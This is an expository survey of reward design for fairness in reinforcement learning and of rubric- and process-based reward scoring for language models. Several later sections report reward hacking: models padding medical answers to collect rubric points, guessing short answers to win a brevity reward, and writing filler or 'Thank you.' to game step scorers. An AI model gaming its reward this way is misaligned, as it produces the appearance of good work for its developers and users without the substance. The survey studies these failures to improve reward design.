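Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter for AI in general. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. The program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, yet it learned to balance several strategic aims. The paper treats reward as a single number, or scalar, and says that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, has taken a stronger position. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, reports that he told them after their 2015 presentation that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective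 problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations are too restrictive. No choice of weights makes certain compromises the best option, such as 0.4 for each person in the example above, and no single number can represent strict priorities among quantities that vary continuously. They would give the agent a list of rewards and a separate rule for combining them. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a general method for maximising reward would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues think that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list with one entry.

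The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, since Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about abilities, from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about goals. An agent might become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that ignores fairness, so Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't refute *Reward is enough*. The theorem does show that weighted combinations leave out many goals that people might want an agent to pursue. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses the same kinds of task to argue that Sutton's hypothesis fails. Someone who shares Harsanyi's view of rationality could defend Sutton's hypothesis by rejecting maximin over expected returns as a goal, because maximin violates independence. But the case for a single reward would then depend on denying that a fair chance matters for its own sake.

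Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and their brains assign a higher value to food when they are hungry. They argue that even if some brain region converts all these drives to a single scale, the conversion rates keep changing. This gives their view some support but does not settle the question, because Silver and colleagues could treat hunger as part of the animal's present situation, so that one fixed reward would give food a higher value to a hungry animal.

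Their practical arguments seem stronger. If people change their priorities, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt without starting again. It can also explain a choice by describing the trade-off, for example that a slightly slower route greatly reduced the risk of hitting someone. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. A system with separate scores for human safety, animal safety and production could recognise that this trade-off was new to it and ask a person what to do. However, learning about several objectives usually takes more computation.

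For fairness in expected results, Zahavy and colleagues' method is a compromise. The agent can be an ordinary program that maximises one number at a time, which supports Silver and colleagues. But something outside the agent has to adjust the rewards based on how each person is doing. This requires the separate scores that Vamplew and colleagues want to keep.

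## Fairness in what actually happens, and the memory it needs

An agent can give everyone a fair expected result and still treat someone badly every time, for example by tossing a coin once to decide which child gets all the doughnuts. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by scoring what people receive in each history and then averaging the scores, weighted by probability. Suppose one policy gives two people (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives them (0.49, 0.49). Nash welfare, taken here as the square root of the product, is 0.5 for the first policy's expected results and 0.49 for the second's. But the first policy's actual results always score 0, so averaging the scores favors the second policy, which always scores 0.49.

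This average is the expected welfare of a policy, and it measures fairness ex post. Because it is an expected utility over histories, a history-dependent reward can express it. The practical question is how much of the history the agent has to remember.

### The two doughnuts with a count

The description of the current situation can include how many doughnuts each child already has. The score is then the lower of the two counts, and the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the score.

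| Count so far (A, B) | Reward for giving to A | Reward for giving to B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

AB and BA now total 1, while AA and BB total 0. If the first doughnut goes to B by accident, the agent earns more by giving the second one to A. In the original proof, there was only one reward for giving A the second doughnut, but this table has two. The reward is still Markov because the count is part of the current state.

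The same method works for any welfare function W. If R lists what each person has received so far and r lists what the next step gives them, the reward is W(R + r) − W(R). In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected total of these rewards is the expected welfare of the final record minus the welfare of the starting one. The rewards therefore serve fairness in actual results. The coin toss for all the doughnuts shows that maximising expected welfare is different from maximising the welfare of expected returns, but Siddique, Li and colleagues state the second as their aim and treat the two as equivalent.

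Siddique and colleagues also give an example in which the best action depends on what each person has already received. An agent can give one more unit to either of two people, and the Gini weights are 2 for the person with less and 1 for the person with more. If they have (10, 2), giving the unit to the second person scores 2×3 + 10 = 16, while giving it to the first scores 2×2 + 11 = 15. If they have (2, 10), giving it to the first person is better.

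### Fairness along the way

*Remembering to Be Fair*, the source of the doughnut example, is the founding paper on this kind of fairness. In it, Alamdari and colleagues also consider at which points in time an agent should be fair. Suppose 80,000 vaccines go to countries A and B over four months. Under one plan, A gets 20,000 a month for the first two months, and B gets 20,000 a month for the last two. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 either way, but the second plan seems fairer because early vaccines prevent more illness.

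Alamdari and colleagues describe such judgements with two functions. A status function takes the history so far and returns a list of how well each person or country is doing, such as the number of vaccines received. An aggregation function turns that list into a score. They then distinguish four kinds of fairness by when the scoring takes place:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month.
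- Anytime fairness looks after every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, such as after each million vaccines.

If the score is minus the gap between the two countries, both plans get a long-term score of 0. With monthly scoring, the first plan's gaps are 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0, so its scores add up to −80,000, while the second plan's add up to 0.

Rewarding each *change* in the score gives long-term fairness, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the final one affects the total. Rewarding the *level* of the score after each step gives anytime fairness. With four doughnuts, AABB and ABAB both end with equal shares, so rewarding changes gives them the same total. But the gaps after each doughnut are 1, 2, 1 and 0 for AABB and 1, 0, 1 and 0 for ABAB, so rewarding levels gives totals of −4 and −2. For periodic fairness, the agent needs only a counter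 to track when the next assessment is due.

Adding up separate scores for each moment gives a total that does not show who was behind. ABAB and ABBA both have gaps of 1, 0, 1 and 0, but in ABAB child A is ahead both times, while in ABBA each child is ahead once. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up, for each person, how far they were above or below the average at each moment, and then penalising the squares of these totals. For ABAB the totals are +1 and −1, which gives a score of −2. For ABBA both totals are 0, which gives a perfect score of 0.

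### What the record has to contain

Keeping counts takes much less memory than keeping the history. For 24 doughnuts and three children, there are 282 billion possible sequences but only 2,925 lists of counts with totals from 0 to 24. About 9.5 billion of the sequences end with eight doughnuts each, and an agent whose reward depends only on the final counts can treat them all alike.

A summary is enough if any two histories with the same summary, followed by the same events, should always lead to the same further rewards. By this test, counts are enough for long-term fairness in the number of doughnuts. They are also enough if the designer scores the counts after every step and adds up the scores, because the agent has already collected the rewards for earlier steps. They are not enough if the designer cares about the worst moment in the history, because the agent must also remember the lowest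 score so far. They are also not enough for the rule that favours ABBA, which requires a running total of how far ahead or behind each child has been.

If only the differences between the children's counts matter, the agent can remember less by subtracting the lowest count from all three, which leaves 901 possible lists. Nash welfare also depends on the size of the counts, which this subtraction discards. Alamdari and colleagues add 1 to each count before taking logarithms, to avoid the logarithm of zero. A doughnut for the child who is behind then raises the score by log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the counts are 0 and 1, but only by log(7/6) ≈ 0.15 when they are 5 and 6.

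Looking only at recent events can require more memory. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) defines fairness over a stored history of interactions, such as job applicants and hiring decisions, which may cover any period. Suppose an agent must be fair over the last twelve doughnuts it gave out. When it gives out a new one, the oldest drops out of the count, so the agent must remember who received each of the twelve, in order. With three children, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences.

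Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for processes with no fixed end, a finite memory can reproduce the status function if and only if two conditions hold. The function must take only finitely many values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to work out which value a history has. Such a machine can track who got the last doughnut, but not how many each child has had, because those counts have no limit. In practice, most tasks stop before the counts become too large to store.

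The number of people is a more serious problem. With ten children instead of three, 24 doughnuts allow about 131 million lists of counts.

### Learning from counts that did not occur

A large memory takes up space and slows learning. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn after each action in each situation. Once the counts are part of the situation, what the agent learns when two children have (3, 1) does not help it decide what to do when they have (4, 2).

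Alamdari and colleagues address this with an algorithm, FairQCM, that makes up extra experiences. The designer knows how a doughnut changes the counts and how the reward depends on them. So if the agent gives A a doughnut at (3, 1), the program can also work out what the same action would have earned at (4, 2), (4, 3), (5, 2) and (5, 3), and learn from all five cases. This is valid because the counts don't affect the rest of the environment, such as which customers come to the shop. The program must choose the imaginary counts before observing the action's result. If it added extra cases only after someone won a lottery, winning would seem more likely than it is. Under standard conditions on learning, the version of FairQCM that uses a table of estimates converges to the best policy.

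The main test was a shop that bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8 at any step, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The agent's reward was the sum of log(count + 1) over all customers' doughnut counts, or 0 if it wasted the doughnut. FairQCM added as many as 32 imaginary experiences per step. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, it reached higher Nash welfare than agents that stored the counts but added no imaginary experiences, and higher than a neural network that had to learn what to remember.

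In the second test, a bank made 40 loan decisions about four people in two groups. At the start, people in one group had a 50% chance of repaying and people in the other had a 90% chance. The bank had to give the two groups similar numbers of loans while making a profit of at least 10%. All the methods reached the profit target, and FairQCM came closest to giving each group the same number of loans.

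These results show that FairQCM learns more from the same number of real decisions, but it also does more computation. In the doughnut test it stored 6,400 experiences and learned from 2,048 at a time, while the agents with ordinary count memories stored 400 and learned from 64. Some of its advantage may come from this extra training.

Siddique and colleagues instead add a record to an agent that has already learned to maximise total reward. A second network estimates how much each action would improve final welfare given the record, and the program raises the probability of the actions that would improve it most. In a simulation with two endangered species, the adjusted agents kept the populations more balanced than agents trained for fairness from the start did. In a simulation with four crops, the adjustment hardly helped. One of the original agents harvested about 700 units of its main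 crop and 0.01 of its scarcest. After the adjustment, the scarcest rose only to 0.03, while an agent trained for fairness reached 52. The method can only reweight the original agent's action probabilities, so an agent that has learned to ignore three of the crops may be hard to correct.

### Why fair results are hard to plan for

Fan and colleagues show how much an agent can lose by having no memory. In their example, one of n people, chosen at random, gets 1. The agent then chooses one person to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. If it remembers who was lucky, it leaves that person out and everyone ends up with 1, so Nash welfare is 1. If it doesn't remember, it guesses correctly with probability 1/n, and a wrong guess leaves someone with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. With a hundred people, its expected Nash welfare is 0.01. Yet if it guesses at random, each person's *expected* result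 is exactly 1, so agents with and without memory would score the same on a test of expected results.

Even with a perfect memory, an agent may be unable to find the best policy in a reasonable time. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee coming arbitrarily close to the best policy. Their proof uses an environment without chance, where goods arrive one at a time and the agent gives each to one of n people, so every policy that does not randomise is a way of dividing the goods. A fast method for finding nearly optimal policies would therefore also solve the problem of sharing out goods that can't be split, which researchers already knew to be hard.

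Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm*, reports that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for that problem can always come within a factor of 1.069 of the best Nash welfare, or about 94% of it. The best guarantee is now Viswanathan's, which is slightly better than a factor of e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445, or about 69%, and is the first improvement on that figure in over eight years.

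This is consistent with the small number of counts for 24 doughnuts, because counts save memory when the goods are identical. If 24 goods were worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to everyone, no two ways of dividing them would give the children the same totals, and the record would have as many possible final values as there are sequences.

Fan and colleagues therefore offer a method that is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It adapts Q-learning by storing a separate estimate of future reward for each person. When choosing an action, the agent adds these estimates to what each person has already received and maximises the welfare of the sum. The estimates converge, but the agent learns them as if nobody had received anything yet, so it can choose badly. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which two people can receive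 a further (1, 1) or (10, 0) and welfare is the product of their totals. If they have nothing yet, (1, 1) is better. If they already have (0, 10), then (10, 0) is much better, because it brings the product to 100 instead of 11. But if this choice lies a few steps ahead, the agent will have stored only (1, 1) for the route leading to it, and may never take that route.

In a simulated taxi service with several pick-up points, the adapted method still achieved higher Nash welfare than fixed weights. With fixed weights, the taxi neglected the harder routes. The adapted method also outperformed an agent that used the same estimates but ignored what people had already received.

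Peng and colleagues fix the problem with the estimates by planning backwards over the situation, the record and the number of steps left. With no steps left, the value is the welfare of the record. With t steps left, it is the highest expected value that any action leads to with t − 1 steps left. Suppose a taxi in district A has three moves left, and each move is either serving a customer in its current district or driving to district B. If it has served no one, it should serve a customer in A. It should then use its last two moves to drive to B and serve a customer there. The taxi is in A for both of the first two decisions, but the best action changes because the record and the time left are different.

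To limit the number of possible records, the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of a chosen size. Its results are guaranteed to be near-optimal if small changes in the record never cause large changes in welfare. The running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it still grows exponentially with the number of people. Over 100 steps with rounding to whole units, there are up to about 10,000 records for two people and 10 billion for five.

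In a taxi simulation with five queues of passengers, this planner achieved an average Nash welfare of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for Fan and colleagues' method and 0 for the other methods. But with two queues and maximin as the goal, it scored 3.00, while serving the queues in turn scored 4.07. Rounding is a likely cause, because exact planning can't do worse than another method and the rounding was much coarser than the guarantee requires. Rounding at every step also means that if someone receives many amounts smaller than one unit, their total still appears to be zero.

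### Replacing the sum with another summary

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards and situations unchanged but replaces the sum over steps with other summaries of the rewards. A sum is easy to compute because the agent can update it one reward at a time. The agent can update the largest or smallest reward in the same way, as well as the mean if it keeps a sum and a count, and the variance if it also keeps a sum of squares. Tang and colleagues show how to adapt standard learning methods to any summary that can be updated like this.

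The median is not such a summary. The rewards 1, 5, 9 and the rewards 4, 5, 6 both have a median of 5, but if two rewards of 8 follow each set, the first median becomes 8 and the second becomes 6. Updating a median exactly can require keeping every earlier reward, so the method excludes medians.

With a reward of +1 for giving A a doughnut and −1 for giving one to B, the summary "minus the size of the total" correctly scores all four ways of giving out two doughnuts. But the agent still needs a record of who got the first one, because the method works backwards from the end and summarises only the rewards still to come. Giving the second doughnut to either A or B scores −1, so the agent might settle on A. It then plans to give the first one to B, which is fair. But if the first goes to A by accident, the agent will still give A the second.

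Changing the summary can also have unexpected effects. In a simulation of landing a spacecraft, Tang and colleagues subtracted the variance of the rewards from their sum. Both good and bad landings produce large rewards or penalties, which raise the variance, so the agent learned to stay in the air. The method did better in an investment test, where it aimed directly for a high average return relative to its variability. It scored 1.12 on that measure on average, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods, but the five runs varied so much that this is weak evidence. Random rewards add a further complication. If two independent rewards are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the larger one is ¾ on average, but the larger of the two averages is only ½. Tang and colleagues leave a full treatment of such cases for later work.

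The choice of summary affects how much an old injustice counts. If an agent gets a fairness score at every step and tries to maximise the lowest one, the worst step counts forever, but nothing the agent does later can raise that minimum, so it has no reason to make amends. If the agent maximises the mean instead, each old injustice counts for less as the history gets longer.

### Letting old shares fade

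Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose having the agent gradually forget the past. At every step, the agent multiplies each person's record by a factor γ below 1 and then adds what that person has just received. If nobody can receive more than u in one step, no record ever exceeds u/(1 − γ). With u = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, however long the process lasts. Rounded to whole units, three people's records then have about 1,000 possible combinations, compared with about a trillion for full totals over 10,000 steps.

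In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, an agent distributed two items per step among ten people, two of whom always valued the items highly. An agent that kept full totals learned to be fair when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading records kept inequality low at every length, even though the researchers measured inequality by people's actual totals since the start.

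Kumar and Yeoh conclude that perfect recall makes learning intractable over long periods. Their evidence is too limited to show this, because every agent trained for a million steps, or only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. They mention that some of the weaker agents seemed to be catching up when training ended. They also didn't try storing only how far each person is ahead of the lowest, which keeps the numbers small as long as the agent is fair.

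Their ethical argument is about latecomers. Alice is alone for ten steps and receives one item at each step before Bob arrives. An agent that equalises full totals will give Bob everything for the next ten steps, which seems unfair to Alice because Bob was not there to miss out on the earlier items. If past items are discounted by γ = 0.9 per step, Alice's total is only about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and his total passes hers after five steps.

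But the record would be the same if Bob had been there from the start and the agent had refused him every time. The next table shows what he could expect in that case under different kinds of memory. In the last column, the agent treats the two equally for twenty steps before it starts to compensate him.

| Memory | Steps of receiving everything until Bob is level or ahead | Gap still on record after twenty equal steps |
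|---|---|---|
| Full totals | 10 | 10 |
| Fading with γ = 0.99 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Fading with γ = 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Last twelve steps only | 6 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, Bob's claim nearly disappears even though nobody has compensated him. An organisation that used such a record could erase what it owes people by waiting. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people became more willing to forgive as time passed. That may explain why letting claims fade feels natural, but it is a poor reason for a program to forgive on Bob's behalf. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full totals suit areas such as education funding, where the aim is to correct old disparities.

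A better status function would separate the two cases without discarding any history. The agent could record how far each person is above or below an equal share of what it gave out while they were present. If Bob has just arrived, he and Alice are both at 0, and she owes him nothing. If he was there and the agent refused him, he is at −5 and she is at +5, and those numbers stay the same until someone makes up the difference.

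## Scoring one answer by summed criteria or by a single overall judgement

For all the fairness rules so far, the designer could write down what to count, such as doughnuts per child. Developers of language models often want something that nobody knows how to define this way, such as a helpful answer or a reasonable proposal for dividing an inheritance. They can instead collect cases in which people preferred one answer to another and train a network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences.

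### Learning a score from comparisons

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model reads the prompt together with one complete answer and produces a single number, the score s. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted chance that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

Suppose the network gives X a score of 2 and Y a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater prefers X is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. The network's penalty is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the rater picks X and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater picks Y. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty over many comparisons. If three raters in four prefer X, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log 3 ≈ 1.1, which makes the prediction exactly 75%. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt,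 so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change them.

The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers through reinforcement learning. Each step adds a word or a fragment of a word, and the model usually gets the score only when the answer is complete. This reward depends on the whole history, but the model needs no extra memory because the text so far records every earlier step.

The score for one answer need not be additive. Suppose a user asks how to share two doughnuts between two children, A and B. The network can give 2 to an answer that proposes one doughnut each (AB or BA) and 0 to one that proposes giving both to the same child (AA or BB). It then predicts that raters will choose a fair proposal over an unfair one 88% of the time and will be evenly split between the two fair ones.

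A reward model that could only add a score for each doughnut would learn nothing from the same raters if the comparisons were equally common. Preferences for AB over BB would raise the score for giving A the first doughnut, and preferences for BA over AA would lower it by the same amount, so all four proposals would end up with the same score.

### Rewards built from chosen features

Some designers restrict themselves to sums on purpose. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how non-experts can build a reward as a weighted sum of measurable features. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. In a driving task, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so trip duration becomes a feature. The designer then removes redundant features and finds the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary trips.

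Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If a passenger would pay £5 to save ten minutes but wouldn't pay £8, a minute counts between 0.5 and 0.8 times as much as a pound. The next question should split the remaining range roughly in half. With more features, the range becomes a region in several dimensions, but the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features.

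Shi and Knox use a linear formula because people can read it, the method for choosing questions requires it, and a designer can put any non-linearity into the features. They also point out that the method never repeats a question, so the answers can't conflict. But this also means that the answers can't reveal that no weights fit. In the doughnut case, someone who prefers AB to BB has told the designer that giving A the first doughnut is good. AA and BA differ in the same way, so the method treats the choice between them as the same question and leaves it out, although the answer would reveal the reversal. The designer has to think of "both children get the same number" as a feature beforehand.

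### A rubric that no weights can repair

A rubric is a checklist for marking an answer. In the usual design, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. An item can concern the answer as a whole, for example whether a proposal gives each child the same number of doughnuts. The reward is therefore additive over the rubric's items, but not necessarily over the goods that the answer divides.

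The sum can still be wrong when items depend on one another. Suppose a user asks which painkiller to take and how much. The rubric has items for naming a suitable drug, stating the right dose, listing warning signs that mean the user should see a doctor, and suggesting ways to ease the pain without drugs. The drug or the dose alone is of little use, but together they answer the question.

| Items the answer meets | Actual value | Sum with weights 1, 1, 3, 3 | Sum with weights 4, 4, 3, 3 |
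|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dose | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Warning signs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other ways to ease pain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drug and dose | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Warning signs and other ways | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Weights of 1 each for the drug and the dose, and 3 each for the warning signs and other ways to ease pain, correctly rank the answers that meet only one item. But they rank the answer with the drug and dose below the answer with the other two items. Raising the drug and dose to 4 each corrects this, but then a dose alone outranks a list of warning signs. No weights can get both rankings right, because if the drug counts for less than the warning signs and the dose for less than the other ways to ease pain, the drug and dose together must count for less than the other two together.

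Moore would have called the drug and its dose an organic unity. As with virtue and happiness, the rubric can account for this with an interaction term, here worth 8, or a single item that requires both drug and dose. Whoever writes the rubric has to notice that the two are connected, and a rubric with twenty items has 190 pairs to check.

### Experiments with rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared a weighted sum with one overall judgement. They had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. In one version, a judge checked each item separately and a formula added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

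The single rating gave the best results overall. It beat a rating given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria from physicians, and by 7% on a set of hard science questions. These figures measure the benefit of giving the judge a rubric, not of avoiding a sum. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights offer more control but can be brittle.

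*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) better isolates the effect of summing, because some of its comparisons keep every item word for word and change only how the verdicts are combined. It measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The figures for a model with 4 billion parameters are averages over three training runs.

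| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in groups, where a group counts only if all its items hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the sum learned to earn easy points. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Edits to the untrained model's answers show why this worked. Naming one more medical item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone doesn't explain the poor results, since a version with half the length limit still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

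This is good evidence that summing the items did harm, but the other ways of combining them recovered only a third to two-fifths of the loss. Every model in the table trained on a rubric ended up well below the untrained one. The effect also varied by subject. In science, changing only how the items were combined recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while in creative writing the summed reward raised appropriateness by 16 points.

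Cancelling an item's credit whenever another item fails can do worse than a plain sum, because judges make mistakes. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics in which some items should count only if others hold, such as credit for using evidence, which should depend on whether the facts are right. If a judge gives a 90% chance that an answer uses evidence well but only a 30% chance that its facts are right, a plain sum counts the evidence item at 0.9. The paper's method keeps a fifth of the credit when a strong prerequisite fails, so the item counts at 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40. On three benchmarks, the average score was 66.4 for the plain sum, 64.0 for a rule that cancelled credit completely, and 72.6 for the graded method.

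A sum can also fail in training even when it ranks the best answer correctly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for a short answer. A short, correct answer earns the maximum of 2. But a short guess is sure to earn the point for brevity, while a long solution that is right 90% of the time earns only 0.9 on average. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4, one model replied with just "1" in eight tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts when brevity counted only for correct answers, which makes it an interaction term, compared with 22% under the plain sum.

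In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, however, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short fiction with a reward that adds up separate verdicts on each criterion. Its stories beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on one overall rubric score. But the summed version also used comparisons between pairs of stories instead of individual ratings, and it introduced the criteria gradually, with half the weight on the newest. The result therefore shows that a sum can work well in a good design, but not that summing caused the improvement.

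All these experiments test the quality of answers, not whether a model proposes fair divisions. They are relevant to fairness only because they show what happens when a reward ignores connections between the things it adds up.

### The weakest step in a chain of reasoning

Developers also add up scores within an answer when a model reasons step by step. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution, and the usual return is the sum of those scores. But one wrong step can ruin a proof, however good the others are. Suppose one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another's two steps score 0.6 each. The sums are 1.9 and 1.2, so the solution with the bad step ranks higher. Adding a harmless remark that scores 0.9 would put it further ahead. Scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step reverses the ranking, 0.1 against 0.6, and extra remarks can't raise that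 score.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimum with the sum on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on about 8,000 problems and tested on five sets of competition-level problems. Before training, the model averaged 39.5%. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. The model had learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, instead of solving the problems. With the minimum, the best version averaged 49.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems raised this to 53.3%.

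The training program still adds the steps' scores, but it first compares the steps and gives almost all of the weight to the worst one, so the total is close to the lowest score. As with the extra item for equal numbers of doughnuts, a person or program has to consider the parts together before the scores are added.

Taking the minimum also has a weakness. In the runs without any reward for correct answers, the model learned at about step 270 to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, since a response with no mathematics contains no bad step.

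A second comparison used the mean instead of the sum. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions without telling it the correct answers. Rewarding the lowest step score raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Rewarding the mean left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model's, even though the mean score rose almost to its maximum of 1. In a mean, as in a sum, high scores on easy steps can offset a low score on a bad one.

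These results count against adding those particular scores, but not against every sum over steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole chain is correct. As with Nash welfare, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The totals for the two solutions above are about −2.5 and −1.0, which is the right order, and a remark with a probability of 0.9 now lowers the total slightly. An empty answer would score 0, the highest possible total, so this reward also needs a check on the final answer.

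### What speaks for each kind of score

The best argument for summed criteria is that people can inspect and correct them. If a chatbot keeps giving doses without naming the drug, a developer can find the criterion responsible and rewrite it, whereas a reward model outputs only a number. For this reason, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call rubrics more interpretable and controllable than overall ratings.

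Scoring criteria separately may also make the scores harder to bias. Reward models trained on comparisons tend to learn to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends judging criteria one at a time because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters, and researchers have found related effects in AI judges. These are reasons to judge criteria separately, but they don't imply that the verdicts should be added up. A developer can check separately whether an answer gives the right drug and the right dose, and still give credit only if both are correct.

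Judging each criterion separately can also give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge, then had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When a stronger judge was used in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

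The same study also provides what may be the best argument for whole judgements. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric can't penalise a fault that nobody listed, but someone reading the whole answer may notice it.

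An overall judgement hides how the judge weighs one quality against another. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters agreed that one answer was more cautious and the other more direct, yet two preferred the cautious answer and five the direct one. With a weighted sum, the designer would have had to state how much each quality counts. A reward model trained on those seven votes would learn only that most raters preferred the direct answer.

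For scoring a proposed division, a mix of overall judgement and separate criteria seems best. The judge should read the whole proposal, because fairness depends on how the shares compare, and should also answer specific questions, such as whether anyone gets nothing and whether equal claims get equal shares. The developer then needs to combine the answers in a way that doesn't let politeness make up for leaving someone out.

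### What the comparisons teach

A network that can represent a preference for fairness may still not learn one in training. Suppose raters compare AB with AA and AB with BB, always choose AB, and never see BA. A score for equal shares fits every comparison, but so does the earlier sum, which adds 1 for giving A the first doughnut and 1 for giving B the second, and so ranks BA last. The network's score for BA therefore depends on how it happens to generalise.

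More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the raters would need to see both sides of the reversal, BA against BB as well as AB against AA. With more doughnuts and children, they can't see every case, so the network must still generalise from a small sample.

A preference between two answers also leaves out the reason for it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on each rubric item determine which answer scores higher, but the preference alone doesn't show which items either answer met. If the fair proposals in the training data were also longer or more polite, a network could predict the raters' choices well by rewarding length or politeness.

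A developer can test for this by writing the four doughnut proposals in the same words, changing only the names, and calculating

s(AB) + s(BA) − s(AA) − s(BB)

On this test, any score that adds up over the doughnuts gives 0, whatever its weights. The network that scores fair proposals at 2 and unfair ones at 0 gives 4. A positive result would show that the network responds to the combination of shares. The developer could then check whether it rewards equality or just any sentence that mentions both children by repeating the test with a proposal that mentions both but gives one of them nothing.

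## Averaging over raters and users in language model training

A reward model that scores a whole answer can give a higher score to an equal division of two doughnuts than to an unequal one. But developers still add these scores together, because they train the language model to raise its average score over all the answers it writes. Each score also comes from a reward model that learned from many raters at once.

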